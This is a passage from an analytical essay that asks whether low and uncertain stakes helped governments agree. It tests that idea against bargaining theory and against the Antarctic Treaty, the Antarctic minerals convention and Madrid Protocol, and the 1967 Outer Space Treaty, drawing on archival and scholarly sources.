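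In Fearon's model of long agreements, from *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) and reported by Zahrnt, states first bargain over the terms and then decide whether to keep to them. The more they value the future, the easier the agreement is to enforce, because a state that cheats loses more when cooperation ends. But valuing the future also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms, so a long agreement can be harder to reach even if it is easier to keep.

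This argument can fail when the disputed income has a low present value, but only if delay is costly. Suppose that a treaty would save each of two governments 4 units a year in military spending, and that they disagree about which of them should get a further 2 units a year from mining. At 5 percent interest, 2 units a year forever are worth 40 units today, ten times what a year's delay would cost each government. If mining will not begin for another 40 years, the disputed income is worth only about 5.7 units today, less than one and a half times the cost of a year's delay. The governments then have good reason to sign now instead of fighting over the mining.

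If the treaty's only benefit is the distant mining income, however, the parties can argue for decades without losing any of it. Low present value therefore makes bargaining easier when what the parties disagree about has a low present value but what they gain by agreeing does not.

Uncertain shares can also weaken Fearon's argument, since a government that cannot tell which terms favour it has little reason to hold out for them. But this may not hold if each extra share of the prize is worth more than the last. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen, 2009) gives an example in which all of something is worth 1 to each side, but half is worth only ¼. An even chance at the whole is worth ½, so both sides would rather toss a coin for it than split it. Small islands can be like this, because half an island may be harder to defend or too small to be useful.

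Even then the two sides could agree on a lottery, but the loser would have to accept the result. Such governments lack the risk aversion that made pooling attractive, so they would not share just because they were unsure who would win.

### Power and ignorance

Stephen Krasner raised a different objection in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Many possible agreements may each leave all states better off than no agreement, but states may disagree about which to choose. Krasner argued that power explains the choice better than their shared interest in cooperating. A powerful state may decide who takes part in the talks, act first so that others have to adapt, or use threats and rewards to change what its preferred deal is worth to them.

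His evidence came from broadcasting, satellite images of the Earth, radio frequencies and telecommunications. States with satellites could photograph other countries without their consent, and those countries' objections did not lead to an agreed regime. But because countries could interfere with one another's radio signals, even powerful states had a reason to want common rules for radio frequencies, and weaker states had some influence over those rules.

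Young could reply that a government must know what it wants before it can use its power to get it. If two radio standards are equally good for everyone today, and nobody knows which will suit which country in twenty years, even the strongest country has no reason to insist on either. In Krasner's cases, states knew which arrangement they preferred, so those cases do not refute the claim that ignorance can reduce conflict over terms.

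The reply is less convincing when a powerful state knows that it would do well under any rule that leaves it free to act. For example, if only its companies can afford to mine the seabed, it can prefer open access without knowing what they will find there. It can also seek a veto or extra votes on later decisions. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) predicted in *Rational Design* that states would keep more control over an institution when they were unsure how circumstances would develop. The two case studies in their project that examined this prediction supported it.

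An early treaty may also have to fit the later balance of power if it is to last. Urpelainen, summarising work on cooperation without an outside enforcer, writes that the division of gains must match the parties' bargaining power and leave them no incentive to defect. Equal shares agreed under uncertainty may no longer meet these conditions if one state later becomes much stronger.

Early agreement can still be easier for reasons that have little to do with ignorance. Urpelainen studied transatlantic talks on chemicals, in which governments agreed to accept one another's test data but failed to agree on common rules for notifying authorities about new chemicals. He attributes the difference to how entrenched incompatible domestic rules had become. This fits the earlier point about organised interests, since governments may know what they want but find it easier to change course before they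 have built institutions around their own rules.

### How treaties leave room for surprises

Governments worried about committing too soon can write flexibility into a treaty. A duration limit ends the treaty after a fixed period unless the parties renew it. A review conference lets them reconsider the rules without necessarily ending the treaty, and an escape clause lets a party suspend some obligations in difficult circumstances. Each makes signing less risky, and a duration limit also partly addresses Fearon's argument because it shortens the agreement.

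These provisions can make cooperation less reliable, especially if governments give up nothing by using them. In the project that Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal edited, B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled escape clauses in trade agreements. They argue that a government should have to give something up when it uses the clause, for example by compensating its trading partners. If governments have to give up too little, they will use the clause constantly, and if they have to give up too much, they may break the agreement instead.

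The project predicted that treaties would be more flexible when states were more uncertain about future conditions, and all five case studies that examined this prediction supported it. It also predicted that states would want more flexibility when they disagreed more sharply about how to divide the gains. Three studies supported this and one did not. Contributors discussed only the predictions relevant to their cases, which Koremenos and colleagues warn could introduce selection bias.

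Barbara Koremenos tested the idea on a random sample of treaties from several policy areas in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). States were more likely to set a fixed duration when uncertainty was high and they were more risk-averse, and less likely to do so when renegotiation would be expensive. She sees a fixed duration as insurance that lets states sign agreements they might otherwise reject for fear that circumstances would change.

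Unlike pooling, this insurance protects a government's ability to change the terms later. Koremenos's results suggest that careful drafting can remove the obstacle uncertainty creates, as the Antarctic review clause may have done. But because the sample includes only completed treaties, it cannot show how often uncertainty prevented agreement.

A shorter treaty can be better even when governments could sustain a longer one. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* compares agreements that require a lot from a few countries for a long time with agreements that require less from many countries for a shorter time. In that model, every country is better off under the second kind.

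Flexibility can also come from vague language, which is harder to measure than an expiry date. Koremenos and colleagues describe the Outer Space Treaty as an institution built around rigid promises, whereas the article in The Space Review emphasises how much its wording left open. A treaty can combine a firm promise not to put nuclear weapons in orbit with loose language about other uses of space, so researchers may need to judge the flexibility of each obligation separately.

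## Were the stakes in Antarctica low and unknown in 1959?

The United States has released the main papers in which its officials worked out their Antarctic policy, so we can compare premises 1 and 2 with what those officials said in private. *The Return of Antarctica and the Origins and Future of Potential Conflict* (2014), which examines the Eisenhower administration's meetings from 1953 to 1959, suggests that officials may have spoken frankly because the subject did not seem urgent. The American papers are a weaker guide to other governments. For example, their account of Soviet motives is guesswork by American officials.

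### What officials thought the continent was worth

In January 1956 President Eisenhower interrupted a briefing to ask what the United States could gain from claiming land in Antarctica, given the expense. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1956), the head of the National Science Foundation replied that very little was known about the continent's economic resources. Eisenhower doubted that minerals would repay the cost of extraction even if somebody found them. He compared a claim to a horse he would have to feed without knowing what use it would be.

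Boggs (1957) sent the National Security Council's planners a draft policy that described Antarctica as having "little or no" present economic value and its other potential values as "not now determinable" (*Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)*). The draft supports premise 1, but it also shows that officials were unsure how large the stakes were.

Newspapers were more hopeful. *Secret Preparations For Gigantic American Antarctic Expedition*, a press report from April 1949, quoted Moscow radio's claim that there was reason to expect uranium. In January 1958 *Reappraisal Of Antarctic Mineral Potential Needed* reported that some people believed an Antarctic coalfield to be among the world's largest. It added that the Antarctic Peninsula, as a continuation of the Andes, might contain tin, copper, gold and silver. These were guesses based on geology,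 and no company was mining in Antarctica.

Whaling, however, was already an industry. The Soviet Union had hunted whales in Antarctic waters since 1946 and was building more whaling ships, according to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958). The treaty did not regulate whaling, because Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas, and a separate 1946 convention already regulated the catch. This fits the prediction that governments will leave profitable activities out of an early agreement.

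Antarctica's military value also seemed small, though that could change. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, saw little strategic value in it but thought its future value impossible to predict (Forrestal, 1948, *The Secretary of Defense (Forrestal) to the Secretary of State*). They worried most about the sea route around Cape Horn, which American ships would need if an enemy closed the Panama Canal. A 1950s document in the Wilson Center's *Excerpt Papers Prepared Historical Division Antarctica* mentions nuclear testing and bases for aircraft and submarines as possible uses.

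Science and prestige mattered immediately. The CIA counted five Soviet bases in early 1958, with another on the way, and thought that research was a major reason for them. Antarctic data could, for example, improve the weather forecasts that Soviet farming and Arctic shipping relied on. The agency found no evidence of current Soviet military interest beyond the military uses of such data, and it did not expect economic interests to be important in Soviet decisions. But it expected the Soviet Union to insist on equal status with the other countries there.

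### What was already in dispute

Seven governments had claimed parts of Antarctica before the treaty: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on and around the Antarctic Peninsula. Each government was confident about which land it owned, even though it did not know what that land would yield.

Britain, Argentina and Chile were also prepared to use some force. In the late 1940s they told one another that they saw no need to send warships south of 60 degrees south in the coming summer, apart from routine visits. This reduced the danger but did not remove it. In February 1952 Argentine sailors at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party, and a year later British forces on Deception Island removed Argentine and Chilean huts and arrested two Argentines. A Foreign Office (1955)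 paper warned that Argentina and Chile might re-establish bases with naval support.

The Soviet stations added a second dispute, since all of them stood on land that Australia claimed. The Boggs draft noted evidence that the Soviets meant to stay after the International Geophysical Year ended in December 1958. The United States had made no claim, but it had spent two decades preparing for one. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) describes how the United States authorised expeditions that could support a future claim while it declined to recognise any other country's.

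Premise 1 is therefore roughly right about minerals but otherwise incomplete. Governments cared enough about territory and rank to risk shooting, although little money was involved. Premise 2 has less support in the papers. Officials said repeatedly that they did not know what Antarctica contained, but the papers do not show them citing uncertainty about whether their own country would gain or lose from a treaty as a reason to recommend one.

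A State Department study attached to the Boggs draft comes closest to the pooling argument, that a country sharing the whole continent need not guess which part will prove valuable. Washington hesitated to claim land until it knew more precisely which areas it might want. The study listed, as an advantage of joint administration with the seven claimants, that the United States would not have to decide yet. But the arrangement under study was limited to eight friendly governments and would exclude the Soviet Union, and the study described Argentina and Chile as unlikely to join.

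### The same ignorance supported opposite policies

Low and unknown stakes were not enough to produce an agreement on Antarctica in 1948. That year the United States first suggested a United Nations trusteeship and then a condominium, under which it and the seven claimants would merge their claims and run the continent together. Only Britain and New Zealand accepted the condominium draft as a basis for discussion. Australia, Argentina and Chile rejected it because it infringed their sovereignty, France also did not want to surrender sovereignty, and Norway saw no need for it.

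Some American officials saw uncertainty about Antarctica's value as a reason to keep American claims there. The Joint Chiefs opposed demilitarising the continent and advised giving up claims, or potential claims, only if the government later determined that the area had no strategic value. Krug (1948), in *The Secretary of the Interior (Krug) to the Acting Secretary of State*, supported a trusteeship on condition that the United States got a fair and proportionate share of both known and potential resources. He also wanted the United States to assert its claims as effectively as possible.

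The Boggs draft drew a similar conclusion nine years later. After describing Antarctica's value as small and unknown, it recommended that the United States claim territory, tentatively on 1 January 1959. At a June meeting, the National Security Council (1957) adopted a policy of announcing a claim once the Geophysical Year was no longer a major consideration. Several of those present disliked the cost. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the country already had a good enough basis for a claim without paying for more scientific work than it wanted.

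Dulles had originally wanted to claim wide areas of Antarctica and keep the Soviet Union out, but by March 1958 he had changed his mind, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958). He now thought that a claim would immediately provoke competing claims, that the other countries would not support excluding the Soviets, and that nobody could remove them without force. He thought a regime that demilitarised the whole area would satisfy American objectives, because the possibility of military bases there was "a matter of great concern". He was thinking of the next twenty years or more.

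Dulles agreed that Antarctica had no likely military use in the near future, but compared it to Alaska, which had seemed to offer little advantage when the United States bought it. He thought any expense of enforcing an agreement would arise perhaps 25 years later. Antarctica's low present value helped his case because it made enforcement look cheap. But he wanted an agreement because the area might become valuable to an enemy.

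Two of Dulles's colleagues argued against his policy because the threat was distant. Admiral Arleigh Burke, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, doubted that Antarctic bases were practical. Acting Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles thought that governments should conclude an agreement when they meant to enforce it, not years earlier, an objection that applies to any pre-emptive agreement. The Council adopted Dulles's policy with a minor change, and Eisenhower approved it. The historian Jason Kendall Moore writes in *A 'sort' of self-denial* (2009) that Washington thereby gave up an objective that many officials had considered more important than science and cooperation.

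Both the circumstances and the proposed terms changed between 1948 and 1959, so comparing the two attempts at agreement can't isolate the effect of any one factor. By 1959 the Soviet Union had stations in Antarctica, the International Geophysical Year had shown that scientists from rival countries could work together, and the United States no longer asked claimants to merge their sovereignty. But minerals were as unproven in 1948 as in 1959, so ignorance about them can't explain why only the second attempt succeeded.

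### How Article IV sets the claims aside

In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven governments to negotiate. Representatives of the twelve met in Washington about sixty times before the formal conference, which ran from 15 October to 1 December 1959. They could not agree on who owned Antarctica, but Article IV allowed them to sign the treaty without settling the question.

The idea behind Article IV was older than the conference. In 1948 Chile answered the American plan with a proposal by the lawyer Julio Escudero to set territorial disputes aside for five years while scientists cooperated. In 1956 the National Security Council adopted the aim of an agreement among friendly countries that would reserve each country's rights until a later settlement. Article IV extends this approach to the Soviet Union and has no expiry date of its own.

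Under the first paragraph of Article IV, a country that signs the treaty does not give up an existing claim or a basis for one, such as the discoveries on which the United States and the Soviet Union relied, and it need not recognise other countries' claims. Australia could therefore tell its voters that it still owned its sector, while the Soviet Union kept its stations there and rejected Australia's claim.

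Under the second paragraph, nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Antarctic Treaty*. Before the treaty, a government might build a hut to strengthen its claim, and its rival might then build another. Huts built after the treaty took effect could not strengthen either claim. This gave governments an immediate reason to sign, since they could stop spending money on competing for title without conceding anything to their rivals.

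Article IV could work even if everyone knew the stakes. Britain and Argentina could each be completely sure of owning the Peninsula and still accept it. But it depends on there being little commercial activity on the land. A scientific station can operate without settling who owns the ground beneath it, but a mine needs someone to issue a licence, collect royalties and enforce safety rules. If companies had been mining coal in the disputed sector in 1959, the parties could hardly have frozen the question of title while leaving everyone's current position intact. Low present value therefore helped make this solution workable, though it does not explain why governments wanted one.

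### Why the treaty does not cover minerals

The Americans had at first wanted rules for resources. The plan the CIA assessed in February 1958 included regulated development and conservation of natural resources in the general interest. Muntean records that the policy Eisenhower approved in March aimed for uniform rules, without preference for any country, on "any possible development of economic resources in the future". The invitation in May listed scientific freedom and peaceful use but not resources, and the treaty contains no rules for mining.

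The treaty most likely left out mining because ownership of the land was disputed. Suppose a company had wanted to mine in the area claimed by Britain, Argentina and Chile. If one of them issued the licence, the other two would have to accept its authority. If an international body issued it, all three would lose an owner's usual power to license mining. If the company needed nobody's permission, the claims would mean little. Any of these rules would have reopened the question of sovereignty that Article IV set aside, and because no company was waiting to mine, governments lost almost nothing by postponing the decision.

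On minerals, then, the treaty is evidence only that uncertainty made it acceptable to postpone a decision. In the pooling model, parties should find it easiest to agree on shares before anyone knows where the wealth is. The negotiators of 1959 were in that position but agreed on no shares, even though their host had wanted rules in advance. One explanation is that seven of the twelve governments already regarded particular sectors as their own, so an equal division would have looked like a loss to them. A defender of premise 3 could reply that these governments would not have accepted a treaty that left out minerals if somebody had found a rich deposit. That is plausible, but it supports the narrower claim that low stakes allow governments to leave a dispute unresolved.

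The treaty did settle some military questions in advance, including a ban on nuclear explosions that Argentina pressed for. On these questions, the record fits fear of a rival better than uncertainty about shares, because every government could see what it would gain if nobody built a military base or tested a weapon.

### What Article XII says about review

The full treaty text, which the National Science Foundation reproduces, neither confirms nor rules out Forethought's suggestion that the review clause partly reflected ignorance about resources. Article XII gives the purpose of the review conference only as "to review the operation of the Treaty". It does not mention resources or any event, such as a mineral discovery, that would bring the review forward. The parties with a vote may also amend the treaty at any time if all agree.

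The treaty continues indefinitely. Since June 1991, the clause has allowed a government to request a conference, though no party has done so. People often misread the clause as a time limit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Antarctic Treaty*, gives the treaty a minimum term of thirty years. Even if a government had requested a conference at once and the conference had immediately approved an amendment, that government could not have left by this route before the middle of 1995, because it would have had to wait two years for the amendment to fail and then give two years' notice.

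Such a slow exit suits governments that wanted protection against one another better than governments that thought Antarctica nearly worthless. Thirty years is also close to how far ahead Dulles was looking when he speculated about future military uses, although nothing in the text connects the two. Ignorance about minerals may have influenced some delegations, but the wording of Article XII is not evidence that it did.

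### The minerals convention of 1988

The postponed question of minerals came up again around 1970, when companies began to ask governments about prospecting in Antarctica. In 1973 the research ship *Glomar Challenger* found traces of natural gas beneath the Ross Sea, and oil prices rose sharply later that year. According to a State Department document, American policy in the 1970s was to oppose commercial exploration and exploitation by any nation while the government sought an international approach. Government scientists were to continue assessing the mineral potential, and the government was to review its position as economic and technical conditions changed. In 1977 the treaty's voting members agreed to discourage mineral activity while they worked on rules.

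Formal talks opened in 1982 and ended twelve sessions later, in Wellington on 2 June 1988, with the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. Its preamble still refers to exploitable minerals only as a possibility, and requires the rules to be consistent with Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty.

The convention dealt with territorial claims by dividing power between institutions. A commission would have to agree by consensus to open any area to exploration. A committee of ten states would then oversee that area, with seats for the country or countries claiming it and for the United States and the Soviet Union. A claimant would therefore have a say in the sector it claimed without other states having to recognise its ownership.

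This outcome counts against a strong version of premise 3. Minerals seemed closer to having value in the 1980s than in 1959, yet governments that had been unable to write mining rules then managed to write them in 1988. But the talks took six years, and the convention allowed mining only if it was approved in several further decisions. The negotiators also still had no proven commercial deposit to divide, so the talks did not test whether governments could agree when the stakes were high.

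The convention never entered into force. It needed ratification by sixteen of the twenty states that had voted on it, including every state needed to set up its committees. This in effect gave each claimant a veto. In May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his government would not sign. France sided with Australia, and the two countries proposed banning mining completely instead of regulating it.

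### What drove the mining ban

Environmental groups had campaigned for years to make Antarctica a world park, and the explorer and film-maker Jacques Cousteau led a large petition in France. Two accidents early in 1989 helped their campaign. In January the Argentine supply ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground near an American station on the Peninsula and leaked fuel. In March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, which showed voters what an oil spill in cold water looked like. In Australia, some ministers also objected to the convention because it gave too little weight to Australian sovereignty and revenue.

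There was no Antarctic mining industry to resist the campaign. Oil prices had fallen by more than half in 1986, and companies had cheaper places to drill. The positions in the earlier example of the mining company and the taxpayers were reversed, because the people who wanted a limit were organised and those who might have profited from mining had no workforce or investment there to defend. Of the mechanisms in the earlier table, the absence of organised interests fits the ban best. Uncertainty about shares explains little of it, because a ban leaves no income to share.

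Governments signed *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually called the Madrid Protocol, on 4 October 1991, and it came into force on 14 January 1998. Article 7 prohibits all mineral activities except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, although journalists often report that it expires in 2048. Under Article 25, the rules become slightly easier to change from 2048.

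Until January 2048, changing the ban requires every party with a vote to agree. From then on, any of them may call a review conference. Lifting the ban would then take the following steps.

1. A majority of the parties at the conference must approve the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote when governments adopted the Protocol.
2. Binding rules must be in force to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
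3. Three-quarters of the states with a vote must ratify the change, including all of the original 26.

If the change has not taken effect three years after the conference adopts it, any party may leave the Protocol with two years' notice. The earliest a party could leave this way is 2053.

The Protocol has an exit clause largely because of the United States. An earlier draft would have let any one of the 26 states keep the mining ban in place forever, and in June 1991 the United States refused to accept it. The US government wanted to avoid permanently closing off an unknown future option. It was not protecting a current industry, because Congress had already prohibited Americans from mining in Antarctica. Forethought's explanation of the treaty's review clause therefore fits the Protocol better than it fits the treaty. In 1991, uncertainty about the size of the stakes was an obstacle to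 a permanent commitment, and an exit clause helped to overcome it.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

The mining ban remains in force in 2026. The United States updated its Antarctic policy in May 2024, and Muntean writes that successive presidents have continued to prefer the treaty arrangement.

The parties find it harder to agree on new measures, because decisions need consensus among the 29 states that now have a vote. At their 2025 meeting in Milan, they again failed to agree on whether to give Canada or Belarus a vote. These disputes have more to do with relations between Russia, China and Western countries than with resources under the ice.

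Fishing is a useful comparison with mining because companies already profit from it. A separate commission, which also works by consensus, regulates the Southern Ocean catch. It created a large protected area in the Ross Sea in 2016, but China and Russia have since blocked further ones. In 2024, its members allowed the lapse of a rule that had spread the catch of krill, a small crustacean, across several areas. The following season, the krill fleet reached the overall catch limit for the first time and had to stop early. The Ross Sea decision shows that governments can restrict an active industry, but it took years of talks. Unlike the mining ban, the protection also expires after 35 years unless the members renew it.

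The main dispute over Antarctic minerals is about prospecting. In 2020 Rosgeo, a Russian state company, announced that surveys of the Antarctic continental shelf pointed to about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas. In 2024 members of the British Parliament asked whether Russia was looking for oil under cover of research. British ministers replied that Russia had repeatedly given assurances that the work was scientific. Rosgeo's figure is an estimate of what the rocks might contain and doesn't show how much could be extracted profitably.

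This is hard to resolve because Article 7 of the Protocol distinguishes scientific research from commercial prospecting by purpose, which inspectors cannot observe directly. The same seismic survey can help a geologist reconstruct a continent's history and help an oil company decide where to drill. American policy in the 1970s likewise combined opposition to mining with surveys of mineral resources. If such surveys continue, by 2048 governments may know much more about which sectors contain oil than they did when they accepted the ban.

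## Were the stakes in outer space low and unknown in 1967?

When governments signed the Outer Space Treaty, the United States was spending far more on space than anyone had ever spent on Antarctica. NASA's civilian programme received about 4.4 percent of the federal budget in 1966, its peak year, and military space programmes brought the total to more than 5 percent. The Soviet Union kept its budget secret, but it had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit and was building a rocket to carry cosmonauts to the Moon. Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that space in general had little value. It could still be true of the particular things the two countries gave up, which matter more for explaining why they signed.

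The United States and the Soviet Union both hoped to reach the Moon first. In April 1961 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Vice President Lyndon Johnson that the United States had an excellent chance of landing a crew there before the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy announced the goal a month later. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said in 1963 that his country was not planning a landing, but in August 1964 his government secretly ordered one for 1967 or 1968. American intelligence analysts tended to think the Soviet programme was behind, but they were not certain. Premise 2 is therefore about half right, because shares were uncertain only between these two countries.

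### The ban on claiming the Moon

The United States pressed for a treaty because a Moon landing was getting close. According to Stephen Buono's history *The Province of All Mankind*, Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned in December 1965 that a treaty on the Moon would be needed within a few years. Within six weeks a Soviet probe, Luna 9, had made the first soft landing there. State Department officials worried that astronauts would arrive before governments had agreed to ban territorial claims, and President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966.

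This timing fits the idea that governments should settle the rules before they know who will win, but the officials' reasons fit it less closely. A State Department position paper warned that claims "would extend existing conflicts beyond the confines of earth" and would restrict access, exploitation and research. The worry about access resembles insurance, since a country is shut out only if another makes the claim. But the worry about conflict would apply even if everyone knew who would land first.

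Uncertainty may also not have been enough to produce agreement, because each side planned to win. Suppose that exclusive control of the Moon is worth 10 units to the country that lands first and nothing to the other, that a dispute over the claim would take 2 units from each, and that a ban on claims would give each free access worth 4 units. A country that puts its chance of landing first at p expects 10p − 2 units without a ban, so it prefers the ban if p is below 0.6. If both countries put their own chances at 70 percent, both expect 5 units without a ban and refuse it.

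If the Moon were worth half as much, control would be worth 5 and access 2, while the loss from the dispute would still be 2. At 70 percent, each country would then expect only 1.5 units without a ban, so it would accept one. Two confident rivals can therefore agree if the prize is small compared with what they would lose by fighting over it.

"Low and unknown" is probably close to an accurate description of the stakes in 1967. Nobody had a use for lunar land, and under the treaty the winner of the race to the Moon would still get the prestige, the rock samples and its choice of landing site. The treaty also left the most valuable question, who had rights to minerals, for later. Article II bans appropriation, including by use or occupation, but does not mention minerals.

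### Nuclear weapons in orbit

American experts doubted the worth of nuclear-armed satellites even before the first satellite was launched. *The Province of All Mankind* traces these doubts back to a 1946 study in which the Douglas Aircraft Company predicted that satellites would be most useful for reconnaissance, weather prediction and communications. A 1955 National Security Council report stated that a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. Eisenhower's science advisers came to a similar view in 1958. That year Donald Quarles, the defence official who also argued against an early agreement on Antarctica, forbade the Air Force to consider orbital bombing in its plans.

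In a 1962 estimate, intelligence analysts expected orbital weapons to be less accurate, slower to react, less flexible and more vulnerable than ground-based intercontinental missiles until the end of the decade. They thought the Soviet Union might still put one in orbit for propaganda, perhaps as early as 1965.

Other experts disagreed. An analyst at the Rand Corporation, a research organisation that advised the government, told Congress that bombing from orbit was feasible if the warhead had several thousand miles to descend. The economist Thomas Schelling thought satellites carrying bombs might strengthen deterrence, because an enemy planning a surprise attack would have one more force to destroy. Roy Johnson, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency, argued that nobody knew what the weapons of the next twenty years would be, so the government should not assume space would have no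 military use. His argument shows again that uncertainty about the size of the stakes can be a reason to refuse a limit.

Low military value does not fully explain American policy either. One policy paper in the State Department's published records recommended keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit "so long as the USSR refrains from deploying such weapons", and seeking a tacit or negotiated ban. If officials had thought the weapons completely useless, they would have cared little whether the Soviet Union deployed them. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency feared that bombers in orbit would lead to weapons for destroying them, and then to defences against those weapons. Each government could save a good deal of money by avoiding this arms race, even if the first bomber had little military value.

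The two governments made the promise in 1963, more than three years before the treaty. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), progress came after an American official, Raymond Garthoff, made clear that his government would not insist on inspection. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then publicly proposed a joint declaration, which became General Assembly Resolution 1884 that October. Article IV of the treaty reused the resolution's wording. So in 1967 the two governments were mainly making an existing promise binding.

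The promise did conflict with some US military aims. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted a loophole in the 1963 statement, according to The Space Review. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning a system of nuclear-armed satellites to destroy incoming missiles. State Department officials concluded internally that such a system would break the treaty, because it would station nuclear weapons in orbit permanently and nobody could tell defensive ones from offensive ones.

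The Soviet Union was meanwhile developing a weapon very close to the kind the treaty prohibited. Its fractional orbital bombardment system would send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. The warhead could fly at an altitude of about 200 kilometres, far lower than an ordinary missile, and approach the United States from the south, where there were no early-warning radars. The Soviet military successfully tested the system two days before the Soviet ambassador signed the treaty.

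The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Weapons and Outer Space*, an unsigned comment of January 1968, complained that the treaty was already crumbling, but accepted that a weapon that did not complete an orbit was technically legal. The American government also held that the tests broke no rule. The Soviet Union never put a warhead in orbit and abandoned the system within twenty years, but when it signed the treaty it kept the one version of an orbital weapon that its military seemed to want.

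### What the two powers kept

Satellite reconnaissance was the most valuable military use of space in 1967, and the treaty does not restrict it. That March, Johnson told an audience in Nashville that photography from space alone was worth ten times what the country had spent on the whole space programme. The photographs had shown American officials how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and the number was lower than they had feared.

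This omission was deliberate. In *The exclusive making of space law*, Cris van Eijk (2025) reconstructed the drafting from several countries' diplomatic archives and found that one secret US aim was to make intelligence satellites legitimate. India wanted space completely demilitarised, which might have called the satellites' legitimacy into question. While drafting the 1963 declaration of principles on which the treaty was based, the United States and the Soviet Union reduced India's demand to a mild reference to peaceful use in the preamble.

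Long-range missiles were also exempt, although they pass through space on the way to their targets. By 1967 the United States had more than a thousand of them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* adds that the treaty did not ban conventional weapons in orbit or most weapons for attacking satellites. The paper describes the military provisions as a way to use space for stabilising deterrence while closing off "unattractive avenues for military competition".

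The leaders protected commercial uses as well. The Soviet Union at first wanted to allow only governments to operate in space, but the United States already had a private communications satellite company and refused. They compromised on the rule that governments must authorise and supervise their companies. In 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted to finish the treaty quickly, partly to keep communications satellites out of it.

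In general, then, the two superpowers banned what had little value to them and kept what was valuable. Many historians go further. *The Province of All Mankind* reports a common view that the treaty was easy to agree on, and that the superpowers would never have signed it if they had had the technology to put useful weapons in space. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons.

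The main evidence against this view comes from nuclear tests. Between 1958 and 1962 the United States exploded five nuclear devices in space and the Soviet Union four. Some scientists thought the radiation could disable incoming missiles, so the tests had a military purpose. The largest, the American Starfish Prime test of July 1962, left radiation in orbit that endangered satellites. In 1963 both governments gave up tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water. They valued satellites more than the space tests they were already conducting, which made a limit more attractive.

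### Where the bargaining was difficult

The American and Soviet drafts of June 1966 were very similar, partly because both borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty and earlier UN resolutions. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80 percent when talks began in Geneva on 12 July. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The Americans quickly accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with any of their plans.

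One of the two hardest disputes was about tracking stations, the ground facilities that follow spacecraft. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted a station for one party to offer the same access to all. This would have affected a real American advantage, since the United States had station arrangements with countries including Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia. Rusk warned that if Moscow insisted, the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign. The dispute fits premise 3, because the parties fought over access that already existed and that one of them had more of.

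The other dispute was about inspecting bases on the Moon, which no country had built yet. The Americans wanted access at all times, while the Soviet Union wanted visits to be reciprocal. The Americans saw this as another case of the Soviet Union refusing inspection, as it did on Earth. A provision may therefore be hard to negotiate even when it has no present value, because it could set a precedent for something that does. The Americans eventually accepted reciprocity with reasonable advance notice, and the Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations.

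The Outer Space Treaty was much easier to leave than the Antarctic Treaty. Under Article XVI, a party could give notice one year after the treaty entered into force and leave a year after that. The first possible departure was in October 1969, three months after Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. Such a short commitment would have done little to protect whoever lost the race. The easy exit fits the low-present-value mechanism better, as do the treaty's broad promises and its omission of mining and of activities that were already useful.

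### Legal models and the choice of negotiators

Some accounts of the treaty give less weight to the stakes. The political scientist M. J. Peterson argued in *The Use of Analogies in Developing Outer Space Law* (1997) that governments worked out rules for an unfamiliar place by comparing it with familiar ones. Treating space like airspace would give each country control over what passed above its territory, while treating it like the high seas would let everyone pass freely and prevent anyone from owning it. Soviet diplomats at first objected to American satellites photographing their country, but their later move towards the high-seas model made agreement possible.

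Analogies probably narrowed the choices. By 1966 both sides were copying existing wording, and arguing about a few differences takes less time than writing a legal order from scratch. But the Soviet change of position also suited Soviet interests. The Soviet Union began operating its own photographic satellites in 1962, and in 1963 it stopped insisting that such satellites be banned. Analogies can therefore help governments coordinate on a rule even if they don't explain why the governments wanted it.

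Van Eijk's explanation concerns who took part. The UN committee on outer space had only 28 members while it was drafting the treaty, and the two superpowers settled the important points in private before the other members saw them. The United States then consulted Britain, Canada and Australia, and shared less with other friendly governments. Van Eijk finds that Chad, one of the African members, spoke only twice in the first decade and missed the 1966 sessions altogether. Several African delegations were tiny, and their diplomats had trouble renting homes in segregated American cities.

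The committee worked by consensus, which in theory gave each member a veto, but a small state that objected risked being blamed for stopping everything. In July 1966 the Indian delegate, Krishna Rao, brought a complete draft treaty of his own, but the Lebanese delegate persuaded him not to submit it in case it disrupted the superpowers' cooperation. That December Liberia's president, William Tubman, unaware that the superpowers had already finished the treaty, asked for a pause of perhaps five years in space experiments that countries had not approved in advance.

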